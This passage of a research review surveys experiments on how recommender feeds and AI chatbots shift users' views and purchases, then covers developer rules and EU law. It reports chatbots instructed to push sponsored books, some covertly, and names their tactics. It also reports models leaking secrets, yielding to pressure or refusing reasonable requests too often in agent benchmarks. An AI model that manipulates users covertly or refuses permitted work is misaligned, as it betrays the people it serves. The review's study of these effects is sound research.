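Other researchers have used browser extensions to reorder posts without the platform's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 X users install one for ten days, using the first three to measure their normal behaviour. For some users, the extension then pushed down posts that expressed partisan hostility or contempt for democratic rules, and their feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.11 degrees on a 100-degree scale. For others, it added such posts, and their feelings cooled by 2.48 degrees. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in hostility between American parties. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

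A larger, longer experiment found smaller effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 users for six months around the 2024 election. Some rankings promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from a range of outlets. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees, and reduced an overall index of hostility by 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence. The extension that reranked the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so a platform that made the same change on every device might see larger effects.

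These experiments show that reordering posts can change how people feel about their opponents. They don't show that the platforms' own rankings do so, because the researchers chose the rankings. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* comes closer to testing this by comparing tweets chosen by an engagement-based algorithm with those in a chronological timeline. Users felt worse about the other side after reading the tweets the algorithm chose. But they reported their feelings right after reading each tweet, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasted. The paper also notes that the Meta experiments couldn't capture how a ranking changes what people choose to post.

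### Listening more without wanting something new

Commercial recommenders are usually built to change what people consume, which need not involve changing their tastes. In an experiment on about 900,000 Spotify users in 17 countries, Aral and his co-authors tested recommendations designed only to increase podcast listening. Some users got suggestions based on their music history, and the rest got the most popular podcasts for their demographic group. The personalised suggestions increased listening and narrowed the range of podcasts each person heard. People may have developed narrower tastes, or they may just have sooner found what they already liked. Removing the suggestions and watching what people chose next would help show which happened.

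*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* separates two ways a recommendation on the film site MovieLens can work, by bringing a film to someone's attention and by indicating how well it would suit them. The second mattered more, especially for less experienced viewers. As with the yogurt advertisements, this suggests that much of the effect of recommendations comes from information rather than a change of taste.

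A persistent change in behaviour can also come from the system learning about the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign backfired by making the platform more engaging, and the effect outlasted the campaign. The data best support the explanation that the recommender learned what would engage people from their reactions to the campaign, then kept supplying it. The recommender changed its behaviour to increase engagement, but it did so by discovering an existing demand. An investigator who saw only the extra engagement could easily mistake that demand for a new taste.

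### Assistants with something to sell

A chatbot can describe the options as well as reorder them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last column below shows the share of books readers named as promoted that were actually sponsored, counting readers who noticed nothing as zero.

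| How readers shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The format made little difference until the researchers told the model to sell. The warning and labels then reduced its success by less than six percentage points, which could be due to chance. Knowing about the promotion seems to have given readers little protection, which is discouraging for the proposal to ask people to consent to being influenced. However, the models persuaded far fewer people when they also had to hide what they were doing.

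The techniques most strongly associated with success were attaching warnings to rival books and describing them in a sentence or two without enthusiasm. The models praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, so the study couldn't show how much the praise added.

Salvi and colleagues argue that the models genuinely convinced readers. They offered every reader a dollar instead of the book they had chosen. Only 30 to 39 per cent of readers in each condition kept the book, but readers in the persuasion conditions kept it about as often as the rest. After the researchers revealed the promotion, that share fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions, so most of the readers who had turned down the dollar still did.

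That rules out some kinds of reluctant compliance, but it doesn't establish a preference shift. The readers were choosing among books that matched their request, and a model that calls one gripping and another slow changes their beliefs about the books. A reader can still want a gripping novel, as she did before, and pick the sponsored one because she trusts the description. The dollar also tested whether readers valued the book at all, not whether they preferred it to the others. Offering to exchange it for a book the model had neglected would have been a better test.

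The experiment shows that changing a model's instructions can sharply increase its influence over what people buy, but those instructions explicitly told the model to persuade. It is harder to tell whether a model would learn to persuade if its developer rewarded sales or satisfaction without mentioning persuasion.

### Assistants asked only to discuss

Models can shift people's views without being instructed to. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed policy proposals from a set of 65, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes on average.

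About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on questions about US politics and 1.30 on questions about AI chatbots. Those averages include the ordinary variation between two answers to the same question, but people who discussed policy changed significantly more than those who discussed travel, so the conversations caused some of the movement.

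Hewitt and colleagues compared the shifts with those in four earlier Deliberative Polls on the same proposals. Opinions tended to move in the same direction in both, which the researchers take as a sign that the influence was broadly beneficial. However, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together in the polls but not after talking to the models. The researchers suggest that chatbots may agree with users more readily than a human opponent would, though they didn't test this.

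The researchers also found that the models had very similar effects on people's views, even though users enjoyed some much more than others. Users rated DeepSeek's model well and GPT-5 poorly on most questions. A company that tracked only user ratings would therefore learn little about how much its model changed people's minds.

Half of the 12 topics concerned how chatbots should behave, a subject in which the companies that make them have a stake. Hewitt and colleagues say that a model's influence is especially concerning if it departs from the polls in a way that benefits the model's developer. They don't report testing for this separately, but their method would allow it.

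### Does the reward cause the shift?

There is good evidence that systems can shift attitudes, and some evidence that systems in ordinary use do. None of these experiments shows that a deployed system shifts people's preferences because its objective rewards doing so.

The X study found that the algorithm increased engagement and made users' opinions more conservative. We would expect this if conservative users were more engaged and the system had learned to make users more conservative. We would also expect it if the algorithm promoted popular posts, those posts happened to lean conservative, and readers' opinions followed. Gauthier and colleagues note that effects on X may also depend on its owner's preferences, which would be an objective other than engagement.

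The re-ranking experiments are only weak evidence of what platforms stand to gain from changing users' feelings. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement when they made users more or less hostile to the other political party. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, rankings that reduced hostility also reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased it on X by 0.32. By these figures, a platform that maximised time would have no consistent reason to make its users hostile. The new posts may also have affected time directly, regardless of their effect on people's feelings, so the results don't isolate how much a platform gains from changing those feelings.

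A platform could run the missing test by adapting the comparison suggested for mediators, training one ranker on engagement over many weeks and scoring another by users' original interests. If users' wishes changed more under the first ranker, and the users whose wishes changed then produced more engagement, the engagement reward would be the likely cause. Outside researchers can reorder a feed with a browser extension, but they can't easily retrain the system behind it.

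### What multi-principal benchmarks measure

Researchers have begun testing assistants that answer to several people, called *principals*. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on three kinds of task. In the first, a chief executive and an engineer gave conflicting instructions, and the model had to follow the one with more authority. In the second, the model had to protect confidential information such as salaries. In the third, it had to arrange a meeting among people who revealed their availability gradually. The models often failed to prioritize consistently when users disagreed, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on.

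Yang and colleagues fixed each user's goals in advance, so their benchmark works like initial-preference scoring. No task measures whether a user wants something different afterwards, but the meeting task could be adapted to do so. If a model can't find a free hour, it might persuade a user that her Friday afternoon off doesn't matter. The researchers could ask her privately, before and after the task, how much the time off matters to her.

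In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) study an assistant that deals with an outsider on one person's behalf. Li works at Pine AI, whose product negotiates bills for customers. They use 75 test items to check for six kinds of failure, such as revealing a secret, giving way under pressure, or refusing reasonable requests from the person the assistant represents. Nine of the 13 models failed in fewer than a fifth of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing too much.

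In one example, an assistant selling a car for someone who wants at least $12,000 wrongly accepts $11,500 from a pushy buyer. None of the six categories covers an assistant that instead persuades the seller to be happy with $11,500. If it succeeded, it would have revealed nothing and followed her latest instructions. The customer-service test that varies whether a customer is short of money comes closer, because it measures which customers an assistant pushes, but it also doesn't measure whether the assistant changes what they want.

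### Developers' rules and EU law

Some developers have published rules about steering users. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, lets a business that builds on Claude restrict what the model does but not turn it against users. Even if the business asks, Claude is not supposed to manipulate users against their interests, for example with false urgency. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, and count selective emphasis and hiding relevant facts as steering. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that adverts would be separate from answers and wouldn't influence them.

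That separation addresses the main risk in the book experiment, where the same model sold books and gave advice. The other rules leave more to interpretation. Models from both companies promoted the sponsored books when the researchers told them to, and recommending one novel over another may not count as working against the reader. A rule that protects users' interests also has to specify which interests, because an assistant that has changed what someone wants may give advice that serves her new wishes perfectly.

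Hewitt and colleagues cite Article 5 of the EU's AI Act as one reason developers need to distinguish harmful from beneficial influence. The article, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation.

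The ban on manipulative techniques covers systems that have this effect whether or not they aim for it, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that a system's objective rewarded manipulation. The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle. Steering a reader to a different $7 e-book would hardly meet it, and the Act's preamble says that ordinary, lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation. A small shift in the preferences of millions of people might not significantly harm any one of them.

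Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling the user. This helps people who choose it early. But on X, switching to the chronological feed didn't reverse the change in people's views, and the activists they had started following still appeared in it.
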